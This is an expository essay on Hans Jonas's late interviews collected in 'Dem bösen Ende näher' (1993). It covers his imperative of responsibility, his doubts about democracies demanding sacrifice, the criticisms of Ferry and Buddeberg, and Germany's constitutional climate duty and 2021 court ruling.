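# Hans Jonas's late interviews Dem bösen Ende näher (1993) and his final pessimism

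## What the book is and the ethics behind it

*Dem bösen Ende näher* ("Closer to the Bitter End") collects conversations with the philosopher Hans Jonas about how human beings treat nature. Suhrkamp published it in Frankfurt in 1993, the year Jonas died. His ethics of responsibility toward future generations had made him famous well beyond philosophy, and interviewers wanted to know whether he expected humanity to live up to it. His answers concern technological power, the collective ability to use science and industry to change nature and human beings globally and far into the future. Jonas judged whether people would restrain that power, whether democracies could act in time, and whether anyone could still avert an environmental catastrophe.

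Jonas, born in Mönchengladbach in 1903, left Germany for England in 1933 and went to Palestine in 1935. According to a portrait in the philosophy magazine *der blaue reiter*, he served in the Jewish Brigade and learned only after the war, back in Germany, that his mother had died in Auschwitz. From 1955 he taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. German philosophers long knew him mainly for his studies of Gnosticism, a religious current of late antiquity whose followers saw the world as worthless and themselves as strangers in it. That changed in December 1979 with *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (*The Imperative of Responsibility*), begun in 1972. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt added to the book's fame by naming it as his holiday reading, and in 1987 Jonas received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. In the *Hans Jonas-Handbuch*, Bongardt, Burckhart and colleagues (2021) call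 it his most noticed work, but they judge that his influence on academic philosophy stayed rather small until recently.

### The collection and its title conversation

Wolfgang Schneider edited the collection, whose subtitle translates as "Conversations on the Relation of Human Beings to Nature". According to the library record of the French edition, *Une éthique pour la nature* (2017), it holds eight conversations that Jonas gave in the 1980s and 1990s. The back-cover text in the same record mentions nuclear disasters and oil slicks, and presents Jonas as an advocate of responsibility and moderation. A sentence cited as "Jonas 1993" may therefore be years older than the book.

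Two journalists from the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, Matthias Matussek and Wolfgang Kaden, conducted the interview that gave the collection its name. The magazine printed it in 1992, probably in May. Hildegarde and Hunter Hannum translated it for the *Graduate Faculty Philosophy Journal*, published at the New School, Jonas's old university. Their version, *Closer to the Bitter End* (2002), is on pages 21 to 30 of a special issue on his philosophy (volume 23, number 1). The repository of the Central and East European Society for Phenomenology lists the same interview under 2001, so citations use both years.

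The German original is also in the critical edition of Jonas's works, the *Kritische Gesamtausgabe der Werke von Hans Jonas* (2012 onward), in a volume on the scope and topicality of an ethics for the future. It appears there among many other late texts, directly before one titled "Fatalism would be a mortal sin". This volume is much broader than the 1993 collection, so a text's presence in it doesn't show that the text was also in the earlier Suhrkamp book. The contents are easy to confuse because, as Bongardt and colleagues point out, Jonas republished many of his texts several times in new combinations. He also gave interviews for quite different purposes. Picht (2023), in *Hans Jonas im Radiointerview*, describes one that the journalist Harald von Troschke recorded when Jonas visited Heidelberg and that first aired in 1988. Troschke was known for radio portraits of about an hour, a format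 better suited to a life story than to a judgment on the state of the planet.

The collection has very different titles in translation. The Italian edition (Einaudi, 2000) is *Sull'orlo dell'abisso*, "On the Edge of the Abyss". The Spanish one (2001), which adds other dialogues and essays, is *Más cerca del perverso fin*, "Closer to the Perverse End". The French title means "An Ethics for Nature" and leaves out the "bad end" of the original. Readers would expect a moral programme from the French title and prophecy from the Italian, but neither title is evidence of how pessimistic Jonas was.

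### The imperative of responsibility

Jonas's views in the conversations rest on his 1979 book, which opens with the image of a Prometheus finally unbound. Science gives this Prometheus unprecedented powers and the economy gives him a restless drive, so he needs an ethics that keeps his power in check through voluntary restraint. The book's starting thesis is that the promise of modern technology has turned into a threat, or has become inseparable from one. The University of Vienna's text sheet *Hans Jonas* quotes this thesis in full.

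Jonas wants a new ethics because the nature of human action has changed. *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (Theis, 2019) sets out his argument that human intervention in nature was superficial until recently, and nature as a whole recovered from it. Moral philosophers could therefore confine themselves to present dealings between people who met each other, without considering the distant future or the existence of the species. Every duty took it for granted that there would be human beings. Modern technology, however, has effects that add up, spread over the whole earth and reach people not yet born. People can now end humanity's existence, and so, Jonas argues, they have a duty to secure it. The speech in his honour at the 1987 award ceremony (Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels, 1987) adds that once people know about the accumulated results of what they do, they can no longer innocently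 disregard them.

Jonas derives from this the imperative of responsibility, which requires the effects of our actions to be compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on Earth. He words it four ways on one page of the German book. In the second wording, he forbids actions whose effects destroy the future possibility of such life, and in the third, endangering the conditions for humanity's indefinite survival. In the fourth, which is positive, he requires us to include the future integrity of human beings among the objects of our present will.

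In the formula, "genuine" means that survival alone is not enough. Jonas was thinking partly of the possibility that, once engineers can redesign our genetic makeup, humanity might continue in a form that had lost what made it worth continuing. "Human" limits the duty to our own species, but quotations sometimes omit the word. Theis's main quotation has only "genuine life", whereas Loehr (2024), in *Das Wesen das sich selbst vernichten kann*, has "genuine human life". The shorter version would make the rule a duty to living things in general. Jonas thought the biosphere might also have a moral claim on us, apart from our interest in it, but he argued for that separately, as Theis makes clear.

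Jonas's rule is clearly modeled on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which asks whether a person could consistently will that everyone act on the same principle. Jonas objects that a person could, without contradiction, will a brief period of prosperity followed by the end of the human species. Because a test of consistency cannot rule this out, he departs from Kant and considers the real effects of what people do. He also addresses his rule to public policy more than to private conduct, since only collective action has effects on this scale.

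Jonas concedes that an obligation to people who do not exist, and have no claim to come into existence, is hard to justify in theory and perhaps impossible to justify without religion. He attempts a metaphysical justification. He changes Leibniz's question of why there is something rather than nothing into the question of whether there *ought* to be something. To say that a thing ought to exist is to say that it has value, so Jonas needs to show that there is value in the world independent of anyone's opinion.

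He looks for it in purposes. A hammer's purpose lies in its maker or user, but a court of law's purpose has to be present in its parts, because judges who did not care about justice would not make a court. A cat that stalks, catches and eats a mouse pursues a series of ends without a plan, driven by a lack it feels. Jonas concludes that purposes exist throughout living nature, well below the level of conscious thought. Some things are good for a purpose and others are bad for it, and in that sense nature is not free of value. His argument then depends on the claim that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that a world with it is better than a world without it.

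Theis considers this metaphysical grounding both the distinctive feature of Jonas's ethics and its most problematic side. In Jonas's example, a mouse is good for a cat, given what the cat is after. It does not follow that it is good that there are cats, still less that anyone has a duty to see that there are more of them. Jonas treats the superiority of purpose over purposelessness as something we grasp directly, so he has no further argument for a reader who does not grasp it. He takes this risk in response to a situation described as nihilism, in which, as the philosopher Gilbert Hottois explains, the technological will sets its own ends against a natural world treated as having no meaning or value. If nature is only raw material, it gives human beings no reason to restrain themselves.

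Jonas's practical rule is less open to challenge than the metaphysics he bases it on. Many people who do not accept the metaphysics still agree that they should not ruin the world for their descendants, and they can follow most of what he says in the conversations on that basis.

### The heuristics of fear

A rule that protects "genuine human life" is of little use to someone who cannot say what that is. Jonas's answer is the heuristics of fear, a method of imagining what could be lost in order to learn what must be protected. It rests on the observation that people recognise an evil far more readily than a good. Most people hardly think about their health until they fall ill, and we would have little reason to prize truthfulness if nobody ever lied. Jonas therefore thinks that philosophers who want to know what we really value should consult our fears before our wishes.

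Unlike illness, the dangers of technological power include a worst case that nobody has experienced yet. Fear of them does not come by itself, so Jonas makes it a duty to produce it. People must first form an idea of the remote effects of their actions, which takes both scientific forecasting and imagination. They must then let that idea move them, although the suffering of strangers in a hundred years does not frighten them as a threat to their own lives does. The title of one text in the critical edition calls the readiness to fear a moral commandment.

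Suppose a government is deciding whether to keep expanding its coal power. Its advisers offer a hopeful forecast, in which warming stays mild and later inventions deal with it, and a bad one, in which harvests fail across whole regions for generations. Under the heuristics of fear, the ministers should dwell on the bad forecast and ask what exactly appals them in it. Part of the answer is that people would die, and part is that the survivors might live in a permanent emergency, fighting over food and water, with no room left to be just to one another or to choose how to live. The ministers learn from this that they care about both the continued existence of human beings and a certain way of being human. These are the "permanence" and the "genuine" of the imperative, under which they must not stake either on the hopeful forecast being right.

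In that last step, Jonas follows the rule that the bad prognosis takes priority over the good one when the stakes are this high and the forecasts disagree. Long-range predictions about technology are uncertain, and technological changes are too fast and too large for people to correct afterwards, as they can with small mistakes. He also argues on moral grounds that a person may gamble with his own life, and perhaps in an emergency with some interests of others, but that no one may stake the existence of humanity. The prophecy of doom, a forecast of disaster made so that people will act to prevent it, applies the same method in public.

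Critics of precautionary reasoning can reply that we can imagine any choice ending in disaster. Loehr lists nuclear power among the technologies with possible harmful consequences, but a country that gives it up may burn more coal. Jonas can answer that his rule applies only where humanity as a whole is at stake and leaves ordinary risks to ordinary calculation. This answer helps with most decisions, but not when both options threaten humanity as a whole, because the rule says to avoid the gamble and every option is then a gamble. Someone then has to estimate which danger is greater, and cannot do so from fear alone.

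### Reading an interview as evidence

Interviewers asked Jonas for an estimate of that kind. The imperative of responsibility states a duty that would bind people just as much if the danger were remote, and it implies no forecast. Whether humanity is heading for a bad end depends on politics, economics and the condition of the planet in a given year. A reader can accept the duty and reject the forecast, or the other way round.

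An interview is a good source for the forecast because it records what Jonas thought at a particular time. In the title interview, held in spring 1992, he could take into account the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, both of which happened after the treatise was published. The treatise also has passages that reflect their time, such as its remarks on autocracy and Marxism, written when the world had two rival blocs. But Jonas spent seven years on the treatise and wrote it for readers of any decade, whereas Matussek and Kaden could ask him how things stood that spring.

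The interview format leaves little room to argue for a claim. Jonas could not repeat his reasoning from Leibniz to the law court and the cat in reply to a journalist, so a claim that seems unsupported in the interviews may be supported in his 1979 book, or may have no support at all. Interviewers also choose the questions, and ten printed pages of answers about catastrophe can make Jonas sound gloomier than he was. A judgment he repeated to different people in different years therefore deserves more trust than a striking phrase he used once.

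## Why Jonas doubted that people would restrain their technological power

Jonas's ethics requires people to give up part of a power they enjoy using. He doubted that they would, mainly because of how this power grows. In *Laudatio*, his tribute to Jonas at the Peace Prize ceremony, the philosopher Robert Spaemann (1987) pointed out that the dangers of this power do not come simply from misuse. Jonas took the same view in his own speech that day, *Technik, Freiheit und Pflicht* ("Technology, Freedom and Duty"). He said that even in peacetime, people do unintended harm by making an ordinary living from the planet, and that the harm grows with their success.

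### How the power grows

In *De la gnosis al Principio responsabilidad* (Greisch, Gillen and Jonas, 1991), an interview for the French journal *Esprit*, Jonas begins his account of where this power came from with seventeenth-century science. Aristotle had studied nature to contemplate it, whereas the new scientists developed a kind of theory that called for practical use. The results went far beyond anything they could have wished or expected.

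In the Peace Prize speech, Jonas said that technology and exact science had been allied for barely two hundred years. All earlier technology, from the first tool onward, handled things of visible size and stayed, so to speak, on their surface. Scientists now work at the level of molecules, where they can make new substances, alter forms of life and release new forces. The environment cannot break down some of these substances. Jonas argued that even the strongest animal competing with other species eventually returns to nature what it took, whereas humans no longer do so in a usable form.

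New abilities do not have to lead to mass use. In the image that opens the 1979 book, the economy supplies the restless drive, and in 1987 Jonas described how it works. Consumers depend on the goods they are used to buying, and a whole economic structure of firms and workers depends on those purchases. Consuming much less would therefore spare the environment but damage the economy. Jonas feared mass unemployment in particular, because it would frighten people more than the distant evil they were trying to prevent. He admitted that he did not know how to avoid it and left the problem to economists.

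Over time, people come to need what they first merely wanted. Jonas told Greisch and colleagues that his contemporaries lived in unprecedented luxury, and that their parents had lived like "poor heroes" by comparison. His example was how much people now travel. They could give up some of this luxury, but not modern technology as a whole, because there were already too many people on earth to survive without it. Jonas therefore rejected any return to a simple life in harmony with nature. Only a limited number could live that way, and he saw a danger that someone would get rid of the rest. Humanity has to keep using technology to exploit nature and can decide only how and how much.

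The damage from technology builds up slowly. In the speech, Jonas compared it to a growing shadow that follows technology's intended and often necessary achievements. He called the time between an act and its harmful effects a period of grace, and these periods become shorter as technology advances. They also explain why people did not notice the danger for so long. He argued that human beings were clear-sighted in acquiring their power but blind in using it, and that they could stay blind as long as the rewards of their victories over nature outshone the penalties.

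### Driving, flying and the atomic bomb

In the 1991 interview, Jonas gives driving a car and taking a plane as everyday examples. He considers neither morally wrong, but he thinks such acts prepare a future more disturbing than the atomic bomb. He says an "everyday apocalypse" has become more important than the sudden and brutal kind.

Jonas mentions driving only briefly, but each part of his account applies to it. Engineers learn to build a cheap and reliable car, and manufacturers have an incentive to sell as many as they can. At first a family buys one for convenience. Then shops and employers move to places that people can reach only by car, and a worker who once drove for pleasure must now drive to keep her job. The exhaust from her trip harms nobody she could name, but hundreds of millions of such trips change the atmosphere, even though no driver wanted that and each had a good reason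 for going out.

Jonas's comparison with the bomb is about control. A government can always decide not to use a nuclear weapon, and since 1945 every government had done so, but nobody can decide in the same way to stop the activities that make up daily life. In the speech he contrasted war, a single and unmistakable crime, with something that creeps up in a thousand ways and is harder to avoid. This comparison makes nuclear weapons look safer than they are, because a war can also begin through an accident or a false alarm, without anyone really choosing it. Jonas's argument holds even if the bomb is the greater danger, because it requires only that people find it harder to refrain from many harmless-looking acts than from one terrible one, and the example of driving supports that well.

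### Where restraint would have to begin

Jonas wanted people to restrain themselves both before they adopt a technology and after they have come to depend on it. In 1987 he suggested that constitutions could require a special decision by the legislature before anyone used a new technology with possibly irreversible effects. He also welcomed smaller delays. When Greisch and colleagues asked whether ethics committees for medical research were becoming bureaucratic, he replied that if they slowed progress a little, so much the better.

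But rules of this kind apply only to what is new. In the speech, Jonas again compared technology to a flood that keeps rising even if nothing more flows in. Most of the danger comes from existing practices, so people would have to restrain their established habits as consumers. He thought they were badly prepared to do this.

One reason is biological. In a conversation from the last year of his life, Jonas (1994) points out in *Responsabilidad y perplejidad* that every organism has to take things from its surroundings to live. All life is greedy to begin with, and immediate needs come first because everything else depends on meeting them. Unlike other organisms, human beings also have room for free choice, which their knowledge has greatly enlarged. They can recognise that something is valuable and still ignore it. Jonas uses this to explain why people so often fail to do what they know they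 should.

Jonas also doubted that people would restrain themselves because our moral feelings respond to people we meet. He said in the speech that justice, respect, pity and love help us out of our selfishness, but that we feel them in the company of actual people and feel nothing similar toward the abstract idea of possible future people. We also have no reason to fear retaliation, which keeps many people honest with their neighbours, because nobody born in a hundred years can take revenge on us. The one feeling Jonas thought might help was parents' care about a future they will not live to see. He hoped that people could extend this care to strangers who do not exist yet.

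Jonas illustrated the difficulty with Goethe's *Faust*. The dying Faust imagines a people living on land won from the sea, who all rush to close the gap whenever the water breaks through the dike. In Jonas's version, the flood now rises inside the dike and pours outward, and we have to protect the ocean from ourselves more than ourselves from the ocean. People who are themselves the source of the danger find it harder to act together, because they lack the visible common enemy that united Faust's settlers.

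Jonas is describing people's motives here, but even the best motives would leave a further difficulty. Suppose the worker sells her car out of concern for people in the next century. She makes the whole sacrifice herself, and the atmosphere is practically unchanged. She might gladly agree to a rule that limited driving for everyone and still see no point in stopping alone. Jonas knew that technological power is collective, and he concluded that only political power could tame it. But he did not clearly separate people who care too little about the future from people who care but cannot rely on one another. People who already care could manage with a rule that everyone has to obey, without the change of heart that the others need.

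Jonas did not think any of this made the outcome inevitable. He told his Frankfurt audience that technology is the work of human freedom, and that people remain free despite the pressures they have created. He placed the main duty on the rich countries because they had the most freedom. They had built the "technological colossus" and were still consuming most of what it produced. He said it would be obscene to preach environmental restraint to the hungry.

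### Knowledge of nature as a part of ethics

People who want to restrain themselves must first know which of their acts do harm, and they cannot find out whether driving does by examining their conscience. Jonas discussed this in an interview by Dammaschke, Gronke and Schulte (1993), *Der ethischen Perspektive muß eine neue Dimension hinzugefügt werden* ("A New Dimension Must Be Added to the Ethical Perspective"), which a German philosophy journal printed in its first issue of 1993. *Responsabilidad y perplejidad* is almost certainly a Spanish version of the same interview. It contains the statement in the German title and the remark about knowledge of nature that Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, quotes from page 35 of the collection. One question refers to the United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro, so the interview took place in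 June 1992 at the earliest.

Jonas wanted to keep the older ethics, with its demands for love of one's neighbour, mercy, justice and faithfulness. But he thought the new reach of human power meant that moral reflection and the natural sciences now had to work closely together. Kant, by contrast, knew a great deal about nature but saw no use for that knowledge in ethics.

An example that Jonas gives in the conversation shows the difference. A person who makes an agreement while secretly intending to break it can discover by reflection alone that this is wrong, since nobody would make agreements if everyone acted like that. The driver can ask the same question about her trip to work, but the answer depends on what exhaust gases do in the atmosphere and how long they stay there. A follower of Kant might reply that the test still works once somebody supplies the facts. That is a fair reply for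 drivers and their contemporaries, and Jonas accepts the test for people alive at the same time, though not for the future of the species.

Jonas's proposal makes moral judgment depend on experts, so it matters a good deal which experts he means. Nielsen-Sikora places his thinking against the background of futurology, the attempt to study the future scientifically, which became popular in the 1960s. Herman Kahn, one of its leading figures, made forecasts for the next two hundred years that, in Nielsen-Sikora's view, had more in common with the Delphic oracle than with strict research. A chemist's measurement of how long a gas remains in the air is much more reliable than a forecast of how societies will respond to it. Jonas needs both kinds of knowledge for his view of the distant future, but only the first deserves the authority he gives to natural science.

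The science that reveals the danger also helped to create it. In the conversation, Jonas recalls Francis Bacon's idea that people should learn how nature works and use that knowledge to act on nature. He had already said in the Peace Prize speech that this same knowledge lets us calculate the distant effects of our actions. He saw no way out of this circle, because even the necessary corrections require new inventions, which bring their own risks. The task therefore never ends, and people will often manage only patchwork.

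### More awareness, the same habits

By the early 1990s far more people knew about the danger than in 1979, when Jonas's book appeared. Jonas told Greisch and colleagues that concern about the environment was already spreading in 1979, but that no philosopher had yet taken it up. This was an exaggeration. As Nielsen-Sikora notes, Georg Picht had written in 1969 that scientific civilisation forces humanity to take responsibility for its future history. Jonas was right, though, about how much attention the subject later received. He estimated that his book had sold about 30,000 copies before the Peace Prize and about 150,000 by 1991. Social Democrats and Christian Democrats in the German parliament had quoted him against each other. In 1992 he remarked that the idea of human beings as a threat to nature, once new and then terrifying, had become banal.

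Jonas saw little sign that people were changing their behaviour. In 1987 he said that experts' warnings had affected public awareness and, through it, "perhaps" private and political conduct. Four years later he described technology as a frantic race that was growing ever more extreme and threatening nature more and more. After the end of communism in Eastern Europe, he warned against celebrating the market economy too soon, because he thought it had made the environmental problem much worse and turned it into an open crisis. Jonas offers no measurements, so his statements are good evidence of what he believed, but not of whether particular countries had begun to pollute less.

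The title of Jonas's 1992 *Spiegel* interview, "Closer to the Bitter End", also suggests that things had become worse, but it is weak evidence that he had become more pessimistic, because magazine editors usually choose their own headlines.

Jonas doubted human reliability long before his 1979 book. Theis reports that in a 1961 essay Jonas called man the mortal trustee of an immortal cause and placed the future of the "divine adventure" on earth in unsteady human hands. According to Theis, he held to that thought into his last writings. Jonas also explained people's lack of restraint in much the same way in 1987, 1991 and 1992. Each time he said that comfortable habits or immediate interests outweigh a distant duty, and admitted that he had no solution.

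However, Jonas became more reserved about hope. He ended his 1987 Peace Prize speech with a modest hope that the world would remain habitable and that humanity would live on in dignity. When interviewers asked him in 1992 what hope his principle contained, he answered that it did not need to contain any, only a duty not to give in to fatalism. He added that he had not claimed to have hope himself. The occasion may explain part of the difference, since a prize-winner thanking his hosts has more reason to sound encouraging than a philosopher answering questions.

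## Whether democracies can demand sacrifice in time

Jonas believed that only political power could tame technological power, but elected governments seemed to him badly suited to the task. In the 1992 conversation, he said that a democracy with elections every four years serves everyday interests, because voters care more about their jobs and incomes in the next few years than about the future of the planet. Suppose a government's experts recommend a steep petrol tax that will mainly benefit people born in fifty years. A commuter who has to pay it now can vote against it at the next election, whereas the people who would benefit have no vote. Voters may well accept the tax once they can see the environmental damage for themselves, but by then it may be too late to prevent it.

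### The case for autocracy in 1979

In his 1979 book, Jonas compared the Western and communist systems by their ability to impose sacrifice. Loehr quotes his conclusion that communist tyranny seemed superior to capitalist liberal democracy as a technique of power for "our uncomfortable purposes". A government that does not depend on votes can order people to consume less. Jonas also thought people would more readily accept having less in a system of equality.

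Jonas went further in some passages. Eva Buddeberg (2017), in *Verantwortung nach Hans Jonas*, quotes his statement that only an elite could take on responsibility for the future, ethically and intellectually, and his demand for redistribution between rich and poor regions of the world, voluntary if possible and forced if necessary. Jonas also considered whether rulers might have to deceive their people. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, discusses his remark that political science might need a "new Machiavelli", who would have to teach in strict secrecy. In the same place Jonas mentions Plato's "noble lie", a myth that rulers tell citizens for the good of the city, although he calls mass deception a dangerous game. Dinneen cites Marianna Gensabella Furnari's objection that such a lie would force on people a responsibility that should come from their freedom.

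But Jonas also criticised Marxism severely in this book, especially the utopian hopes of the philosopher Ernst Bloch. According to Loehr, he thought socialist states would not use their power well because they were committed to maximising production, competed with capitalist states, and worshipped technology even more than the West did. Jonas took the Marxist phrase "humanisation of nature" to mean nature's complete subjugation. He wanted people to give up the Marxist utopia, mainly because he thought pursuing it would itself lead to catastrophe.

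Loehr concludes that Jonas clearly preferred a free system, as long as it could limit the bad use of freedom. Jonas called every extension of freedom a big bet that people would use it well more often than badly. The only advantage he saw in communism was therefore its capacity to act, and a government that can ration petrol can also decide to use it for more steelworks.

### After the collapse of communism

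Jonas told Greisch and colleagues in 1991 that the miserable outcome in the East had greatly surprised him. When they asked which political system could bring technology under lasting control, he answered that he was groping in the dark. He knew of no policy that would lead voters to accept heavy sacrifices and strict discipline for future generations.

His most basic example was having children. He thought couples should have no more than two, but that democracies had only weak means of limiting something so intimate. He admitted he had no acceptable solution. Birth rates have since fallen to about two children per woman or fewer in many democracies, including India, without a national limit on family size. Jonas was therefore too pessimistic about this example, but it tells us little about whether democracies can demand sacrifice, because many couples wanted smaller families.

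In 1992 Jonas's interviewers reminded him that he had pointed out advantages of communist rule. He corrected them, saying he had only weighed these advantages. He had expected a planned economy to treat nature with more moderation because it could hold down people's consumption. But he said pollution was much worse in the East, and he still did not really understand why.

His own 1979 criticism of Marxism explains much of this. A state factory manager with a production target to meet has little reason to spend money on filters, and people living downwind in a dictatorship cannot vote the government out or complain freely in a newspaper. A defender of authoritarian rule could rightly reply that these governments never made protecting nature their main aim, so we cannot tell from their record what a determined one could do. But citizens who give a ruler unlimited power to protect nature cannot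 make sure that he keeps to that aim.

The collapse did not convince Jonas that democracy would do better in the long run. He said in 1992 that he had been sceptical about both systems and remained so. He hoped that democracy and the market economy would prove to be the right form of government for this danger too, but he could not be sure and thought nobody could. He also had no idea what would be better than democracy in this respect.

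The interviewers suggested that caring for nature depends on people reaching an understanding with one another, which is itself a democratic principle. Jonas called this an excellent argument. He said a freely reached consensus would be the best basis, but it would have to be global, and he did not see how rich and poor countries would all agree to it voluntarily. He thought it would also have to cover population policy, including how many children people may have. He saw no democratic way to reach such a consensus, though he saw no alternative to it either, and he said that an honest philosopher should admit his perplexity.

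Jonas changed his mind about autocracy between 1979 and 1992. He no longer believed that communist governments had been better able to protect nature, but his doubts about voters stayed the same.

### Tyranny or ruin

Jonas's best-known statement on this subject comes from an essay outside the collection. Semdé (2009), in *Éthique et politique chez Hans Jonas*, quotes it from the French translation: tyranny "would always be preferable to disaster". Jonas adds that he would morally approve of choosing tyranny if the choice ever arose. The German text is in *Philosophische Untersuchungen und metaphysische Vermutungen* ("Philosophical Investigations and Metaphysical Conjectures"), a 1992 volume of his essays, but he may have written it some years earlier.

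In the surrounding passage, which Buddeberg quotes, Jonas predicts that if the ecological crisis worsened, people would lose their material standard of living and then their democratic freedoms, until only a tyranny trying to save them remained. He would accept even this if ruin were the only alternative, because he thinks the capacity for freedom belongs to human nature. A tyrant can banish freedom from public life for a time but cannot extinguish it, so it can return as long as human beings survive. Jonas writes that we may therefore accept "a pause of freedom" in humanity's outward affairs for the sake of physical rescue.

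Here Jonas ranks dictatorship as a lesser evil than disaster, but he does not recommend it. A doctor can likewise prefer amputating a leg to letting the patient die without recommending amputation to people who can still be treated. To recommend dictatorship, Jonas would have to show that no other course was left and that a dictator would prevent the disaster, and he argues for neither. He predicts that people will end up under tyranny if they fail to restrain themselves.

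The statement is open to doubt even as a ranking. The imperative of responsibility protects *genuine* human life, and a permanent tyranny might leave people alive without it. Jonas relies on the tyranny being temporary, and he says openly that hope takes priority over fear here. By his own heuristics of fear, he should have started from the worse forecast, in which the tyrant keeps power and does not stop the crisis. Semdé asks how long freedom would be suspended, and whether choosing tyranny over catastrophe just means choosing another catastrophe. Jonas has no good answer, because he sets his own rule aside in the case where rulers would gain most from an exception.

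Dinneen defends Jonas against the charge of ecological authoritarianism. He reads the remarks on tyranny and the noble lie as examples of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten readers into changing willingly before force became the only option. This reading fits the essay well, since Jonas describes the loss of freedom there as part of the disaster. It fits the 1979 comparison less well, because Jonas would be unlikely to call tyranny the better instrument for the task if he wanted readers to fear it.

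### Ferry's and Buddeberg's objections

The French philosopher Luc Ferry attacked Jonas in *Le nouvel ordre écologique* ("The New Ecological Order", 1992). As Pesqueux (2015) explains in *Le nouvel ordre écologique de Luc Ferry*, Ferry distinguishes people who protect nature for the sake of human beings from those who want to reduce the suffering of all sentient creatures, and from radical ecologists, who treat nature itself as having rights. He counts Jonas among the radical ecologists, whose position he considers anti-humanist because it gives human beings no special place. He also fears that a programme to reduce the human population could be accompanied by a questioning of democracy. In a passage quoted by Semdé, he says Jonas's book has become the "bible" of part of the German left.

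Ferry's classification is wrong on the rights of nature. In 1991 Greisch asked Jonas about the philosopher Michel Serres's proposal for a "natural contract", and Jonas rejected the idea that nature could be a party to one. He said that only a being that can make claims on others and recognise their rights in return can hold rights in that sense. He did not think little of human beings either. In the same interview he said that humanity does not need improving, and asked whether there could be a better Michelangelo or Beethoven.

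Ferry could point to Jonas's further remark that whatever brought us forth may demand that we not destroy creation. Buddeberg, too, finds it unclear whether Jonas wants to protect nature for its own sake or as a condition of human life. But Jonas calls the future of humanity the first duty, which an anti-humanist would not do. The charge that he is hostile to democracy has more support, in his remarks about an elite and about compulsion. However, he mostly objects that democracy may not work, and a person can fear that parliament will act too late without wanting to abolish it.

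Buddeberg's criticism is harder to answer. She asks who is supposed to bear the responsibility that Jonas describes. Individuals have too little influence. "Humanity" cannot act, because it consists of people who each pursue their own ends and make their own decisions. If an elite is to act for everyone, Jonas would have to explain what entitles it to rule, how it knows enough to prevent the disaster, what stops it from serving itself and who will end its rule. Buddeberg quotes Jonas against himself here. In a discussion of eugenics, he asked who should decide and on the basis of what knowledge, and replied that anyone who claimed to have such knowledge should be disqualified for claiming it.

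The philosopher Hans Blumenberg, a longtime friend of Jonas, had a related doubt about experts who supervise technology. Fiedler reports in *Umweltschutz und Theodizee* that Blumenberg thought inspectors who understood the work well enough to control it would soon side with the people they inspected, while the others would understand too little to be useful. An ecological dictator would depend on such inspectors, and no independent press or opposition could expose their failures.

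Buddeberg sees more promise in Karl-Otto Apel's idea of co-responsibility. Apel bases ethics on what people must already accept when they argue seriously with one another. She also considers making political institutions responsible, as Jonas had hinted. This would help with Jonas's problem, since a court or an agency can outlast an election and hold the next government to a promise. Semdé makes a similar case for democracy based on public deliberation. He notes that green parties formed in democracies, and that ten candidates in the 2007 French presidential election signed an environmental pact. But candidates risk very little by signing a pact, so this is better evidence of public concern than of readiness for sacrifice.

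Jonas doubted this approach. He told Greisch and colleagues that Apel and Jürgen Habermas, the other leading advocate of such an ethics, argue in a circle, because they assume honest and well-meaning participants, who would probably agree on the good anyway. Real groups have often agreed on unjust things. People not yet born cannot take part in the discussion, so they need rules that protect them even when everyone present would prefer to ignore them. In 1991 Jonas still wanted such rules in the constitution, as he had in his Peace Prize speech, because short-term majorities could not easily change them there.

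### Germany's constitutional duty to future generations

Germany adopted a rule of this kind in 1994, the year after Jonas died. Article 20a of its constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life "also in responsibility for future generations". Blumenberg had written in 1990 that only a timely death could spare him from seeing an article that called on citizens to preserve "creation", but parliament left out that religious word. The article sets no deadline or amount, and it leaves the task first to ordinary legislation, and so to the elected majorities that Jonas distrusted.

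Its most important test came in 2021, when the Federal Constitutional Court decided complaints by young people and others against a 2019 climate law. The law required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, but did not adequately regulate reductions after that. The judges reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited amount more carbon dioxide if it was to do its part in limiting global warming, and that the law allowed people to use up most of this amount by 2030. Later governments would then have to restrict almost every part of life very suddenly. The judges therefore ruled that the law already endangered the complainants' future freedom, and ordered parliament to set out the reductions after 2030.

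Jonas feared that people might have to give up freedom in order to survive. The judges required earlier emissions cuts to preserve more of people's freedom later. But they relied on the basic rights of people already alive and stated that unborn people cannot yet hold such rights. They did not find that parliament had violated Article 20a itself. The ruling protects someone born in 2100 only because her interests largely coincide with those of people who were young in 2021.

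Within months, parliament raised the target for 2030 to 65 per cent and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. This is good evidence that a democracy can bind itself for decades ahead. But a target for 2045 does not yet cost voters money, and the government met much more resistance when it tried to change how people heat their homes. In 2023 it weakened its plan to phase out new oil and gas boilers after a bitter public dispute, and in 2025 the parties that formed the next government promised to abolish the resulting heating law. In 2024 parliament also relaxed the climate law, so that a ministry no longer had to present an emergency programme whenever its sector missed its annual target.

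In March 2025 parliament changed the constitution again to allow 500 billion euros of new borrowing for infrastructure and for climate neutrality by 2045. Future taxpayers will benefit from much of this investment, but they will have to repay a large part of the debt. German politicians have found it easier to promise emission cuts and borrow for them than to ask today's voters for the sacrifice Jonas had in mind.

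## What Jonas thought could still avert catastrophe

Jonas doubted that arguments would persuade voters to accept sacrifices, but he thought disasters might. On page 14 of the collection, in a passage that Nielsen-Sikora quotes, he says he has "eine gewisse Hoffnung auf die Erziehung durch Katastrophen", a certain hope in education by catastrophe. He adds that such events may still have a healing effect in time. The 1992 interview on ethics and natural science begins around page 24, so this passage very probably comes from the title conversation of the same year.

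Rasini (2022) quotes a fuller version from the Italian translation in *Sulla possibilità del futuro* ("On the Possibility of the Future"). There Jonas wants terror to achieve by force what reason has not, and he calls his hope paradoxical. He had written his ethics to make people act before harm came, and its heuristics of fear requires only an imagined disaster. Now he hoped that harm itself would make them act, but this education by catastrophe requires a real disaster with real victims.

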